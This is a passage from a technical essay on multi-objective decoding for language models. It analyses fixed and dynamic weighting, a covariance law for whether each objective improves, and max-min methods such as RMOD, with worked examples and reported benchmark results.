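Σₖ wₖ (Jₖ(π_w) − Jₖ(π0)) ≥ KL(π_w ‖ π0) / λ ≥ 0

The weighted sum can't fall. Whenever the policy changes, the sum rises, so at least one objective must rise too. This holds for each prompt separately, so it is stronger than a guarantee about averages over prompts.

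But the inequality doesn't prevent losses on the other objectives. An objective with a weight of 0.1 could lose up to 9 points for every point that all the others gain. The Wi-Fi example shows how the outcome depends on the weights (again treating the three continuations as complete responses, with λ = 1):

| Weights, helpfulness / conciseness | Change in helpfulness | Change in conciseness | Change in weighted sum |
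|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.3 | +0.80 | −0.12 | +0.53 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | +0.40 | +0.35 | +0.38 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.00 | +0.83 | +0.41 |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | −0.60 | +1.53 | +0.89 |

Fixed weights give a Pareto improvement here if the weight on helpfulness is between 0.5 and about 0.67. The size of the gain in the weighted sum doesn't help identify this range, because the two largest gains in the table both come with a loss on one objective.

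The guarantee is also about expected scores, so it applies to a policy that samples its responses. MOD as Shi and colleagues use it always picks the highest product. Suppose π0 gives probability 0.4 to a response with a weighted score of 0, and 0.06 to each of ten responses with a score of 1. Its expected score is 0.6. At λ = 1, tilting multiplies each 0.06 by 2.72, which gives 0.16. This is still below 0.4, so even an exact search for the highest product returns the response with a score of 0. That score is no worse than that of the reference model's most probable response, but worse than the reference model's average. The guarantee holds only if the baseline uses the same kind of decoding.

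### Whether dynamic weights are needed

In theory, the weights don't need to change during the response to avoid lowering an objective, even though the wrong fixed weights can lower one. This is because of the shape of the set of achievable scores.

The set of achievable expected scores is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Given any two policies, we can flip a fair coin before writing the first token and follow one policy or the other to the end. The expected scores of this mixture lie halfway between those of the two policies, and a biased coin gives any other point on the segment between them. The mixture is itself a policy, since its next-token probabilities can be computed from the prompt and prefix, so its expected scores are also achievable.

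Every point p on the Pareto front maximizes some fixed weighted sum of the objectives. No achievable point lies in the region of points higher than p on every objective. The achievable set and this region are both convex and don't overlap, so a flat surface (a line, with two objectives) separates them. The direction perpendicular to this surface, pointing towards the region, has one component per objective. None of these components can be negative, because the region extends upwards without limit on every objective. Scaled to sum to 1, they are weights for which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than p.

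The argument still works with a limit on KL divergence. A mixture's KL divergence from π0 is at most the average of its components' divergences, so the policies within the limit also form a convex set. Apart from ties, the policy that maximizes a weighted sum within the limit is a tilt with fixed weights and some strength λ. So for any policy that dynamic weighting produces, some fixed-weight tilt of whole responses does at least as well on every objective, with no greater KL divergence. If dynamic weights can achieve a Pareto improvement over the reference model, fixed weights can too.

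This result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but several problems can arise in practice. The most obvious is that nobody knows the right weights. In the Wi-Fi example, finding the range from 0.5 to 0.67 required every response's probability and scores, and another prompt would have a different range. One set of weights for all prompts can reach any point on the Pareto front of average scores, but improving the result on every prompt may require different weights for each one.

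Decoding is also approximate. An exact token-by-token version of the tilt would weight each next token by the average of exp(λ × final weighted score) over the reference model's completions. Value-based methods instead use exp(λ × average weighted score). If one token always leads to a score of 5 and another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, both have an action value of 5. But at λ = 1 the exact rule increases the second token's weight about 74 times as much as the first's, because later steps can steer towards the 10. The exact averages also must be recomputed when the weights change, so one value model per objective no longer works for all weights. Without exact values, fixed weights can miss part of the front, and whether dynamic weights then do better depends on the approximation.

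Restricted model parameters cause a different problem, because the coin flip may need two separate models if no parameter setting of a single network reproduces it. The set of scores that network can achieve may then be non-convex, and some of its best trade-offs may not maximize any weighted sum. This matters mostly for training.

The same issue arises for individual responses. Suppose three responses score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.8, 1.8). No weights give the third response the highest weighted sum, because one of the others always gets at least 2. Nothing is lost in expected scores, since a coin flip between the first two averages (2, 2). But a person who reads only one response gets either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and might well prefer the balanced response.

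### Newer methods with fixed weights

Most recent work on fixed weights aims to make steering more efficient or more precise. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces separate models for each objective with one small reward model that takes the weights as an input. It builds on GenARM, which trains one reward model per objective to score each token by its log-probability, then steers a frozen language model with the weighted sum of those scores. PARM inserts a small matrix that depends on the weights into the reward model's added parameters. During training, it draws random weights and minimizes the corresponding weighted sum of prediction losses. During decoding, it multiplies the frozen model's token probabilities by the reward model's, raised to a power that sets the strength of the steering.

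Lin and colleagues tested the methods on 1,500 safety questions, using the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B and eleven weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Method | Hypervolume | Weighted score, averaged over weightings |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

The reward model can also be much smaller than the model it steers. A PARM with 1.1 billion parameters steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on three objectives, reached a hypervolume of 82.12, against 44.38 for GenARM, and generated 512 tokens in 39 seconds rather than 48. If GenARM's separately trained reward models were exact, their weighted sum would already give the right tilt, so PARM's lead suggests that such models are some way from exact. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) go further in *UniARM* by letting the weights rescale and shift features that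 all objectives share. They report a hypervolume gain of 18.5% on the safety task, with PARM as the leading earlier method.

These results don't establish a Pareto improvement over the reference model. The tables in *PARM* compare steering methods with one another but leave out the unsteered model, and both metrics can rise while an objective falls. Lin and colleagues describe their reward model as Pareto-optimal because it minimizes a weighted sum of losses, which measure how well it predicts people's preferences on each objective. Even if no other reward model predicts preferences on one objective better without doing worse on another, the responses their model steers towards can still score lower on some objective than unsteered ones.

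Some methods avoid training. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) write two prompts per objective, one to elicit high-scoring responses and one to elicit low-scoring ones, and compute the ratio of the token probabilities under the two prompts. They then take a weighted average of these ratios, but the tilt needs a weighted average of their logarithms. The guarantee for the weighted sum therefore doesn't apply, even with perfect prompts.

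Putting all the weight on one objective is also a fixed weighting, and it shows clearly how the other objectives can go either way. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, used process reward models, which score the individual steps of a response. At each step the program samples several candidates, keeps the one with the highest score on a chosen objective, and continues from there. (Users can also set weights in their system, but these combine the output layers of a specially trained model and do not mix the process reward models.) The results for mathematics problems and for programming tutoring were as follows:

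| Task | Guidance | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | none | 0.685 | 0.513 |
| Mathematics | accuracy | 0.763 | 0.472 |
| Mathematics | engagement | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Tutoring | none | 0.640 | 0.338 |
| Tutoring | accuracy | 0.713 | 0.266 |
| Tutoring | engagement | 0.651 | 0.466 |

Guidance for accuracy made the responses less engaging on both tasks, while guidance for engagement raised both scores. But the accuracy gains from engagement guidance are small. The mathematics figures are consistent with 500 problems answered three times each, which would make the gain of 1.6 points about one standard error. In the paper's training experiments, the same unmodified model scored 0.711 for accuracy, above the 0.701 with engagement guidance. If that run is the baseline, engagement guidance trades some accuracy for engagement and is no longer a Pareto improvement.

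On a third task, guidance for any one of helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness raised all three scores. Helpfulness guidance, for example, raised honesty from 0.304 to 0.405. These objectives seem to overlap enough that almost any weighting helps all of them, although trained reward models both guided and graded the responses.

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theory of what the weights do during decoding. A small model proposes seven candidates for the next step of the response. Three sets of add-on parameters, one each tuned for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, score every candidate. The program rescales each objective's scores to have the same mean and spread across the candidates, then combines them using the user's weights. It runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons and samples the next step, with higher-rated candidates more likely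 to be chosen.

According to one theorem, a tournament that meets six conditions, such as not depending on the order of the candidates, must rate each candidate by summing, over its rivals, an increasing function of the score gap divided by a measure of uncertainty. Karmakar and colleagues concede in their supplement that the proof that no other form qualifies is "not airtight". Even a complete proof would not show that the winning text improves on unsteered text, because the theorem only classifies ways of ranking candidates.

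Another theorem treats the weights as coordinates on the candidates' Pareto front. Unless the scores are rescaled, an objective's influence is its weight times the spread of its scores. In Karmakar and colleagues' experiments, the typical spread was 0.0050 for harmlessness and 0.0008 for honesty, so they calculate that equal weights gave honesty 9% of the influence. Turning the rescaling off lowered the honesty grade from 0.660 to 0.414. The theorem also guarantees that, for each candidate on the outer edge of the front, some set of weights will select it as the randomness of the selection goes to zero. This guarantee covers seven candidates at a single step, excluding any that lie in a dent in the front. It doesn't extend to complete responses, and the experiments used a fairly random selection, with a temperature of 8.

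Rescaling also changes the effective weights from step to step, even though the user's weights stay constant. Dividing scores by their spread is the same as weighting the original scores by wₖ divided by that spread, and the spread differs at each step. If the candidates barely differ in harmlessness, for example, rescaling magnifies the tiny differences. The program therefore optimizes a different weighted sum of the original scores at each step, so the guarantee for fixed weights no longer applies.

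Karmakar and colleagues tested seven weightings on 120 prompts, with a language model as the judge. The averages over all weightings were:

| System | Quality | Safety | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 |
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 |

Swiss-Knife improved quality and honesty but lost 0.011 on safety, so it is not a Pareto improvement on these figures, though it could pass a test that allows losses of a few hundredths. Its safety score was below the unsteered model's at all seven weightings, even with all the weight on harmlessness (0.973 against 0.981). MOD scored highest on safety but refused two-thirds of the prompts, a much worse result than in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

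The weights also gave users little control. With all the weight on honesty, Swiss-Knife scored 0.649 for honesty, while two mixed weightings reached 0.694. Part of the reason may be that half of each pairwise comparison depends on the small model's estimate of the candidate's fluency, regardless of the user's weights. The scoring is also slow: Swiss-Knife generated 2.1 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model.

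## When one decoding step can improve every objective

A tilt that raises the weighted sum can still lower an individual objective. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that when the tilt is small, whether each objective rises or falls depends on its covariance with the weighted score. The covariance is positive if responses with a high weighted score also tend to do well on the objective, and negative if they tend to do badly on it.

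### The covariance law

At a decoding step, the covariance between objective k's action value and the weighted score s is

Cov(Qₖ, s) = Σ_z π0(z) (Qₖ(z) − Vₖ) (s(z) − s̄)

where s̄ is the average of s under π0. Suppose the program draws one token from the tilted distribution and the reference model writes the rest. The expected final score on objective k then changes by

λ Cov(Qₖ, s) + O(λ²)

where O(λ²) is an error that shrinks at least as fast as λ². For a small enough λ the first term outweighs the error, so the objective rises if the covariance is positive and falls if it is negative.

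To derive this, start with the exact change. The tilt multiplies each token's probability by exp(λ s(z)) / Z. This multiplier averages 1 under π0, so the change in objective k is

Σ_z π0(z) Qₖ(z) (exp(λ s(z)) / Z − 1) = Cov(Qₖ, exp(λ s) / Z)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for whole responses, and it holds at any strength. When λ is small, exp(λ s) is approximately 1 + λ s and Z is approximately 1 + λ s̄, so the multiplier is approximately 1 + λ(s − s̄). Adding a constant doesn't change a covariance, so the covariance of Qₖ with the multiplier is approximately λ Cov(Qₖ, s).

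Lu and Jiang state their law for training, where the starting distribution is the current policy, the outcomes are whole responses, and λ is the size of a training step. But the proof requires only a starting distribution, bounded scores and a tilt, so it also applies to the tilt at a decoding step.

The law suits decoding better than training. A training update changes parameters that many responses share, so Lu and Jiang need further conditions before the law applies to real updates. A decoding program can set each token's probability directly. In training, the law also averages the covariance over prompts, so an objective can rise overall and still fall on some prompts. At a decoding step, the law applies to a single prefix.

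Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with two responses, one good and one bad for some objective. If the bad response has probability p, the covariance is

p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(s_good − s_bad)

The first three factors are positive, so the sign depends on which response has the higher weighted score. For example, suppose the good response scores 1 on the objective and the bad one 0, their weighted scores are 1 and 2, and they are equally likely. The covariance is −0.25, so a tilt with λ = 0.1 should lower the objective by about 0.025. The exact formula gives the same result, with p rising from 0.5 to 0.525. Training repeats the step, and each repetition adds the same amount to the log-odds of the bad response, so its probability approaches 1 and the objective keeps falling.

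### Finding weights that help every objective

The weighted score is a sum, so its covariance with an objective is also a sum:

Cov(Qₖ, s) = w₁ Cov(Qₖ, Q₁) + … + w_K Cov(Qₖ, Q_K)

Let C be the K × K covariance matrix of the action values under π0. The sum above is then the kth entry of Cw, so a small tilt with weights w improves every objective if every entry of Cw is positive.

For the Wi-Fi prefix, the advantages on helpfulness and conciseness give

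C = [[1.5, −1.5], [−1.5, 4.5]]

With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on conciseness, helpfulness changes by 3w − 1.5 per unit of tilt and conciseness by 4.5 − 6w. Both changes are positive if w is between 0.5 and 0.75. At full strength (λ = 1), both objectives improved over a narrower range of w, from 0.5 to about 0.67.

Engineers who design for several criteria at once face the same question of whether such weights always exist. Jean-Antoine Désidéri's 2009 report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, describes a phase of optimization in which all criteria improve together. His 2012 paper, *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, gives a way to construct a direction that improves every criterion. Each criterion has a gradient, the direction in which changing the design variables affects it fastest. The method picks the shortest weighted average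 of these gradients. According to Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, this average either has length zero or gives a direction that improves every criterion.

The same idea works for next-token probabilities, with the squared length replaced by w′Cw, the variance of the weighted score. (The prime turns the column of weights into a row.) The argument below for a decoding step is derived here and does not come from those papers.

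Let w* be the weights that minimize w′Cw, and let m be the minimum. Shift a small share t of the weight from w* to objective k alone. The variance becomes

m + 2t((Cw*)ₖ − m) + a term in t²

This can't be below m, because m is the minimum, but it would be for small enough t if (Cw*)ₖ were less than m. Therefore (Cw*)ₖ ≥ m for every objective, which means each objective gains at least m per unit of tilt under a small tilt with weights w*. Every objective whose weight is positive gains exactly m, since the weighted average of the gains is m and no gain is smaller than m.

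If m is positive, a small tilt with these weights strictly improves every objective. If m is zero, the weighted score has no variance, so the weighted advantages must cancel at every token that π0 can produce:

w₁* A₁(z) + … + w_K* A_K(z) = 0

For any other policy on the same tokens, the changes in the objectives, weighted by w*, add up to the average of this expression under that policy. That average is zero, so the changes can't all be positive. This holds exactly, for large changes as well as small ones. Therefore, at a single decoding step, if any policy can strictly improve all the objectives, a small tilt with suitable weights can too.

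A Pareto improvement can still exist when the minimum variance is zero. Suppose the next token makes no difference to safety. Putting all the weight on safety then gives a variance of zero, and no policy can raise the safety score at this step, but helpfulness may still rise while safety stays the same. If the advantages cancel under weights that are all positive, however, no Pareto improvement exists at that step, because any gain on one objective must come with a loss on another.

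With only two possible tokens, objectives that prefer different tokens always cancel in this way, because raising either token's probability hurts one of them. So in Lu and Jiang's example, no reweighting could help both the objective that prefers the good response and another that prefers the bad one. A third token can make it possible to improve both. Exact cancellation is unlikely with thousands of tokens, but the guaranteed gain can be tiny. For two objectives with variance 1 and correlation ρ, m is (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.5 if they are uncorrelated but only 0.005 if ρ is −0.99.

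Sener and Koltun give a formula for the minimizing weights with two objectives. In terms of C, it is

w₁ = (C₂₂ − C₁₂) / (C₁₁ + C₂₂ − 2C₁₂)

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. For the Wi-Fi prefix, the weight on helpfulness is 2/3, and both objectives gain 0.5 per unit of tilt. For more objectives, Sener and Koltun use an iterative method that needs only the matrix of inner products, so a decoding program could run it on C.

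This calculation takes much less computation at a decoding step than in training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) estimates that the original method takes about 10¹² operations per update with ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, because it compares gradients that have one entry per parameter. At a decoding step with ten objectives and 50 candidate tokens, computing C takes roughly 5,000 multiplications once the action values are known.

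In training, a zero minimum shows only that the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change of the parameters improves every objective at first order. Sener and Koltun note that such a point need not be Pareto-optimal. At a decoding step, a zero minimum means that no policy can strictly improve every objective, because expected scores are linear in the token probabilities.

### Unequal scales

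Now suppose the first objective varies much more than the second:

C = [[100, −5], [−5, 1]]

The standard deviations are 10 and 1, and the correlation is −0.5. Three equally likely tokens with these advantages produce this matrix, apart from rounding:

| Next token | π0 | A, objective 1 | A, objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | +12.25 | 0 |
| b | 1/3 | −12.25 | +1.22 |
| c | 1/3 | 0 | −1.22 |

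There is an obvious way to improve both objectives here, which is to move probability from c to a. Equal weights do something else. They give a, b and c weighted advantages of about 6.1, −5.5 and −0.6, so the tilt takes most of the probability from b, the best token for objective 2. The changes per unit of tilt depend on the weight given to objective 1:

| Weight on objective 1 | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
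|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +47.5 | −2 |
| 0.167 | +12.5 | 0 |
| 0.091 | +4.55 | +0.455 |
| 0.054 | +0.676 | +0.676 |
| 0.048 | 0 | +0.714 |

Any weight on objective 1 strictly between 0.048 (1/21) and 0.167 (1/6) improves both objectives. The minimum-norm weight, 0.054, improves each by 0.676 per unit of tilt. Equal weights harm objective 2, but only because the two objectives differ in scale.

Dividing the first objective's scores by 10 makes both variances 1 and the covariance −0.5, so equal weights raise each objective by 0.25 per unit of tilt. On the original scale, these weights correspond to 0.091 and 0.909. Karmakar and colleagues similarly prove that, for their candidates, rescaling changes which weights reach each trade-off but not the set of trade-offs that weights can reach.

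For two objectives whose scores have equal variance, equal weights improve both under a small tilt unless the objectives are perfectly opposed. With three objectives, equal weights can lower one. If objective 1 has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others, and they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, equal weights lower objective 1 by 0.067 per unit of tilt and raise the others by 0.3 each. Weights of about 0.46, 0.27 and 0.27 would raise all three by about 0.13.

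The minimum-norm weights also depend on how the scores are scaled, although whether safe weights exist does not. A gain of 0.676 is about two-thirds of a standard deviation for objective 2, but less than a tenth of one for objective 1. A developer who wants comparable gains can rescale the scores before minimizing.

Differences in scale cause the same problem in real training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. They used GRPO, a method that samples a group of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version adds the rewards together first. Ichihara and colleagues prove that each reward's correlation with the training signal then depends on its covariance with the total, which is the quantity in the covariance law with equal weights. Their own version rescales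 each reward within the group before adding. In this table, the first number is translation accuracy and the second is readability:

| Model | Before training | Rewards added directly | Rewards rescaled, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.62, 0.86 | 0.69, 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.65, 0.67 | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.69 |

Adding the rewards directly lowered accuracy for all three models. One Llama output scored 0.99 for readability because it wasn't in Japanese and so contained no difficult Japanese words. With rescaling, no score fell. Two models translating into Chinese showed the same pattern. Some gains are only 0.01, which could be chance, and the results come from many training steps, so they don't test the law for a single step. But they show that equal weights can worsen one objective even when other weights would avoid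 the loss.

The examples also show why weights may need to change during a response. The safe range is 0.5 to 0.75 at the Wi-Fi prefix and 0.048 to 0.167 in the three-token example. If both matrices arose at different steps of the same response, no fixed weights would be safe at both. This is consistent with the earlier result that some fixed-weight tilt of whole responses does at least as well as any dynamic method, because that tilt can lose on an objective at one step and make up the loss at another. A rule that protects every objective at every step doesn't allow such temporary losses.

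### When the prediction fails

The covariance law is a first-order result, so a strong tilt can reverse a gain that it predicts. The Wi-Fi example with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is such a case. The predicted changes are +0.6 for helpfulness and +0.3 for conciseness per unit of tilt, but conciseness soon departs from the prediction:

| λ | Helpfulness, predicted | Helpfulness, exact | Conciseness, predicted | Conciseness, exact |
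|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0.33 | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.68 | +0.41 | +0.52 | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1 | +0.60 | +0.80 | +0.30 | −0.12 |

At first, "and" gains probability mainly from "because", the token that leads to the least concise answers. As "because" becomes rare, more of the gain has to come from the full stop, the token that leads to the most concise answers.

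A slight increase in λ changes an objective in proportion to its covariance with s under the current tilted distribution. An objective peaks when this covariance falls from positive to zero, as conciseness does here at λ ≈ 0.33. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of condition to choose how strongly to optimize an imperfect reward. In one of its theorems, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, but this doesn't hold for every reward. Suppose four tokens have weighted scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1 on some objective. If their reference probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 10⁻¹ : 10⁻⁴ : 10⁻⁹, each drop is steeper than the one before, so increasing λ concentrates probability on each token in turn, and the objective rises, falls and rises again. An objective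 that improves at one strength therefore may not improve at every lower strength.

Decoders that keep the best of several candidates can have the same problem, since choosing from many candidates acts like a strong tilt. If the program draws two tokens from π0 at the Wi-Fi prefix and keeps the one with the higher weighted score, helpfulness and conciseness both rise by 0.375 on average. With four draws, helpfulness rises by 1.05 and conciseness falls by 0.07. A program that knows the action values can compute the exact change in every objective at its intended strength, instead of relying on the first-order prediction, and weaken the tilt if any objective would fall.

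All of this requires the true action values, and small errors in them can matter when the chosen weights are near the edge of the safe range. In the example with unequal scales, suppose the true covariance is −6 instead of −5. The weight of 0.054, which seemed safe, would then lower objective 1 by 0.27 per unit of tilt. The weight of 0.091, found by equalizing the variances, would still improve both objectives. Strong tilts also magnify errors in the scores. Overestimating a token's weighted score by e multiplies its odds against every other token by an extra factor of exp(λe). An error of 1 makes those odds 2.7 times too high when λ = 1 and 20 times too high when λ = 3.

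## Weighting the worst-served objective

A decoder with good action values can search for weights that raise every objective at once. A better-known approach gives the most weight to whichever objective scores lowest. This protects neglected objectives but can lower the others, so it guarantees a Pareto improvement over the reference model only if the scores measure gains over that model.

### Max-min as a game

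The max-min criterion judges a policy by its lowest expected score. The best policy is the one that achieves

max_π min_k Jₖ(π)

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion* (Byeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of traffic lights at a junction. An engineer may care more about the longest wait on any one road than about the total wait on all of them.

The minimum is awkward to optimize directly because it has a kink wherever the worst objective changes. Weights offer a way round this. The lowest possible weighted average of several numbers puts all the weight on the smallest one, so

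min_k Jₖ(π) = min_w Σₖ wₖ Jₖ(π)

Max-min is a zero-sum game in which one player picks the policy to maximize the weighted sum of the objectives and an adversary picks the weights to minimize it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed the theory for agents that learn from rewards. For each set of weights, they take the highest weighted sum that any policy can reach. They prove that this value is a convex function of the weights, so a downhill search can find its lowest point, which equals the max-min score.

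The right weights don't always lead to the right policy, though. In one of the paper's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions that score (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The adversary's best weights are equal, so the actions' weighted sums are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. An agent that always chooses the same one of the first two actions maximizes the weighted sum but scores 0 on one objective. Always choosing the third action would give a lower weighted sum but a better worst score of 1. Choosing between the first two at random, with equal probability, averages 1.5 on both objectives. Park and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for randomness, which makes the best policy unique and, in this example, close to an even split between the first two actions.

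Byeon and colleagues update the policy and the weights together, and also give the adversary a bonus for spreading its weights. Without that bonus, it would put everything on the current worst objective. They prove that the policy and weights converge to the equilibrium of this modified game when the numbers of states and actions are finite and the values are exact. But the proof requires a very large bonus for the adversary. Its condition implies that no equilibrium weight is more than about 3% larger than another, so the theorem covers only games whose solution is close to using equal weights. (The algorithm can still run with a smaller bonus.)

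### How RMOD chooses each block

Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD), the method of Son and colleagues, plays the max-min game at every decoding step. The policy chooses the next block of tokens, and a KL penalty takes the place of the bonus for randomness:

max_π min_w λ Σₖ wₖ Σ_z π(z) Qₖ(z) − KL(π ‖ π0)

For any given weights, the best policy is the tilt, and the highest achievable value is log Z. The adversary therefore looks for the weights that minimize

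log Σ_z π0(z) exp(λ Σₖ wₖ Qₖ(z))

This function is convex and has only K inputs, however many possible blocks there are. At its minimum, every objective with a positive weight has the same expected score under the tilted policy. Any objective with zero weight has an expected score at least as high.

At the Wi-Fi prefix with λ = 1, the solution puts a weight of 0.594 on helpfulness and 0.406 on conciseness. Both expected scores rise from 6 to 6.38.

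The practical algorithm has five steps:

1. Before deployment, train a value model on responses from π0 to predict the final score on each objective from a prefix.
2. At each decoding step, draw K candidate blocks of B tokens from π0. The main experiments used 16 blocks of 16 tokens.
3. Predict the action value of each candidate on each objective.
4. Start from equal weights and adjust them over several rounds, moving weight away from objectives with high values.
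5. Append the candidate with the highest weighted value, then return to step 2.

Adjusting the weights adds little time because it reuses the predictions from step 3. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for the same kind of decoder with constant weights. Drawing and scoring the candidates adds far more time, since the reference model alone took 0.32 seconds. Luo and colleagues use the same adversary in MATO but set the weights with a single formula instead of adjusting them over several rounds.

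### What the proofs cover

Son and colleagues prove that each set of weights has exactly one best policy, that choosing the weights is a convex problem, and that the optimal weights and their best policy form a Nash equilibrium at each decoding step. These results assume exact action values and a sum over all possible blocks, but RMOD uses learned values and a handful of candidate blocks.

RMOD's final step departs further from the theory, because it always takes the top candidate instead of sampling the next block as the equilibrium policy does. At the Wi-Fi prefix, "and" has the highest weighted value, and 16 draws will include it 99% of the time. Choosing it gives 8 for helpfulness and 5 for conciseness. This lowers the worst score from 6 to 5, whereas the exact solution raised it to 6.38. Later blocks may recover some of the loss, since RMOD gives conciseness more weight when its predicted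 score is low.

The published formula for adjusting the weights also differs from the weight problem in two ways. It multiplies each candidate's contribution by π0(z), although the candidates are already drawn from π0, so each block's probability is counted twice. It also omits the requirement that the weights sum to 1. If the program rescales the weights after each round, they settle where the product of weight and expected score is the same for every objective, instead of where the expected scores are equal. In the Wi-Fi example, even with the exact sum over tokens, the weight on helpfulness would stop at 0.52, and helpfulness would gain only 0.09 while conciseness would gain 0.72. The released code may differ from the formula on both points.

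Son and colleagues report that a low λ gives fairly even weights and a high λ concentrates them on the worst objective, but solving the problem exactly can have the opposite effect. For small λ, the function to be minimized is approximately λ times the weighted average of the current values Vₖ, so minimizing it puts all the weight on the objective with the lowest value. Suppose we add 2 to every conciseness score at the Wi-Fi prefix, so that conciseness starts at 8 and helpfulness at 6. The exact weight on helpfulness is then 1 at λ = 0.5, 0.86 at λ = 1 and 0.69 at λ = 2. The reported pattern probably comes from the adjustment rounds, which start from equal weights and move them in steps that get smaller as λ decreases.

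### Raising the minimum can lower another objective

Adding 2 to every conciseness score wouldn't change the policy with fixed weights. But under max-min with λ = 1, the same change turns a gain of 0.38 on conciseness into a loss of 0.70, because conciseness now counts as the better-served objective and loses most of its weight.

The same thing can happen when the scores share a meaningful scale. Suppose the reference model nearly always writes response A, but B and C are also possible:

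| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Lowest score | Change from A | Lowest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3, +0.3 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +0.05, +0.05 | +0.05 |

If λ is large enough to overcome the KL penalty, max-min picks B because B has the highest minimum score. Compared with A, B scores 0.3 higher on safety and 0.3 lower on helpfulness. Only C is a Pareto improvement over A. A developer who considers a safety score of 0.2 unacceptable may well prefer B, but would be trading helpfulness for safety.

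### RMOD's results

Son and colleagues tested RMOD with gemma-2-2b-it, a small instruction-tuned model, on three datasets. One is Anthropic's set of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. On that dataset, GPT-4o judged the responses to 1,024 prompts, and the worst-case win rates against the reference model were as follows:

| Method | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Model fine-tuned on RMOD's responses | 57.9% |
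| Same decoder with equal weights | 57.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 54.6% |
| MO-DPO | 52.8% |

MO-GRPO here means ordinary GRPO training on an equal-weight sum of the two rewards, not the method of the same name that rescales each reward first. MO-DPO trains on pairs of responses ranked by the same sum.

RMOD leads equal weights by 1.5 points, about the standard error of any one of these rates, so the lead could easily be chance. The metric also barely separates robust methods from one-sided ones. Drawing 16 complete responses and keeping the one with the highest helpfulness reward, ignoring harmlessness, achieved 58.5%. The difference is clearer on the reward models used for training, where the worst-case reward was 1.27 for RMOD, 1.12 for equal weights and 0.78 for MO-GRPO.

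The fine-tuned model in the second row is perhaps the most practical result. It was trained on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts, generates a single response at the reference model's speed, and scored about as well as the decoder with equal weights.

On the second dataset, UltraFeedback, the objectives were safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Equal weights gave up some safety to improve the other four. RMOD protected safety, its lowest-scoring objective, but gave up some performance on the others, a loss that Son and colleagues describe as minimized. When they removed safety, RMOD had higher average scores than equal weights on all four remaining objectives, which mostly do not conflict. On those averages, RMOD is a Pareto improvement over equal weights.

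Compared with equal weights, RMOD can raise the lower score while reducing the higher one, or raise both, as two sample prompts show. When the model was asked about the ugliest part of its body, its response with equal weights scored 1.883 for harmlessness and −0.346 for helpfulness, while its response with RMOD scored 1.414 and 1.148. When it was asked for a bad word, RMOD raised harmlessness from 0.315 to 1.523 and helpfulness from 1.008 to 1.516.

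On the third dataset, ValuePrism, the model writes one-sentence comments on everyday situations, and a scoring model rates each comment on up to ten values, such as autonomy and compassion. RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights throughout, but both did worse as the number of values grew. Part of the decline seems to come from a few difficult values, not only from their number. When Son and colleagues added the values in reverse order, the worst-case reward was already lower with two.

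In the UltraFeedback experiment, Son and colleagues rescaled each objective using the mean and standard deviation of the reference model's scores. This partly fixes the problem of the arbitrary zero, because zero becomes roughly the reference model's average and max-min compares gains over that average. But the average covers all prompts, so RMOD can still lower safety on a prompt where the reference model is unusually safe.

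### Maximizing the smallest gain

The full repair is to measure gains from the current prefix. The argument here is a new derivation, not a result of Son and colleagues. In the RMOD game, replace each action value Qₖ with the advantage Aₖ, and let Gₖ(π) be the expected gain, the average of Aₖ under π. The policy should then maximize

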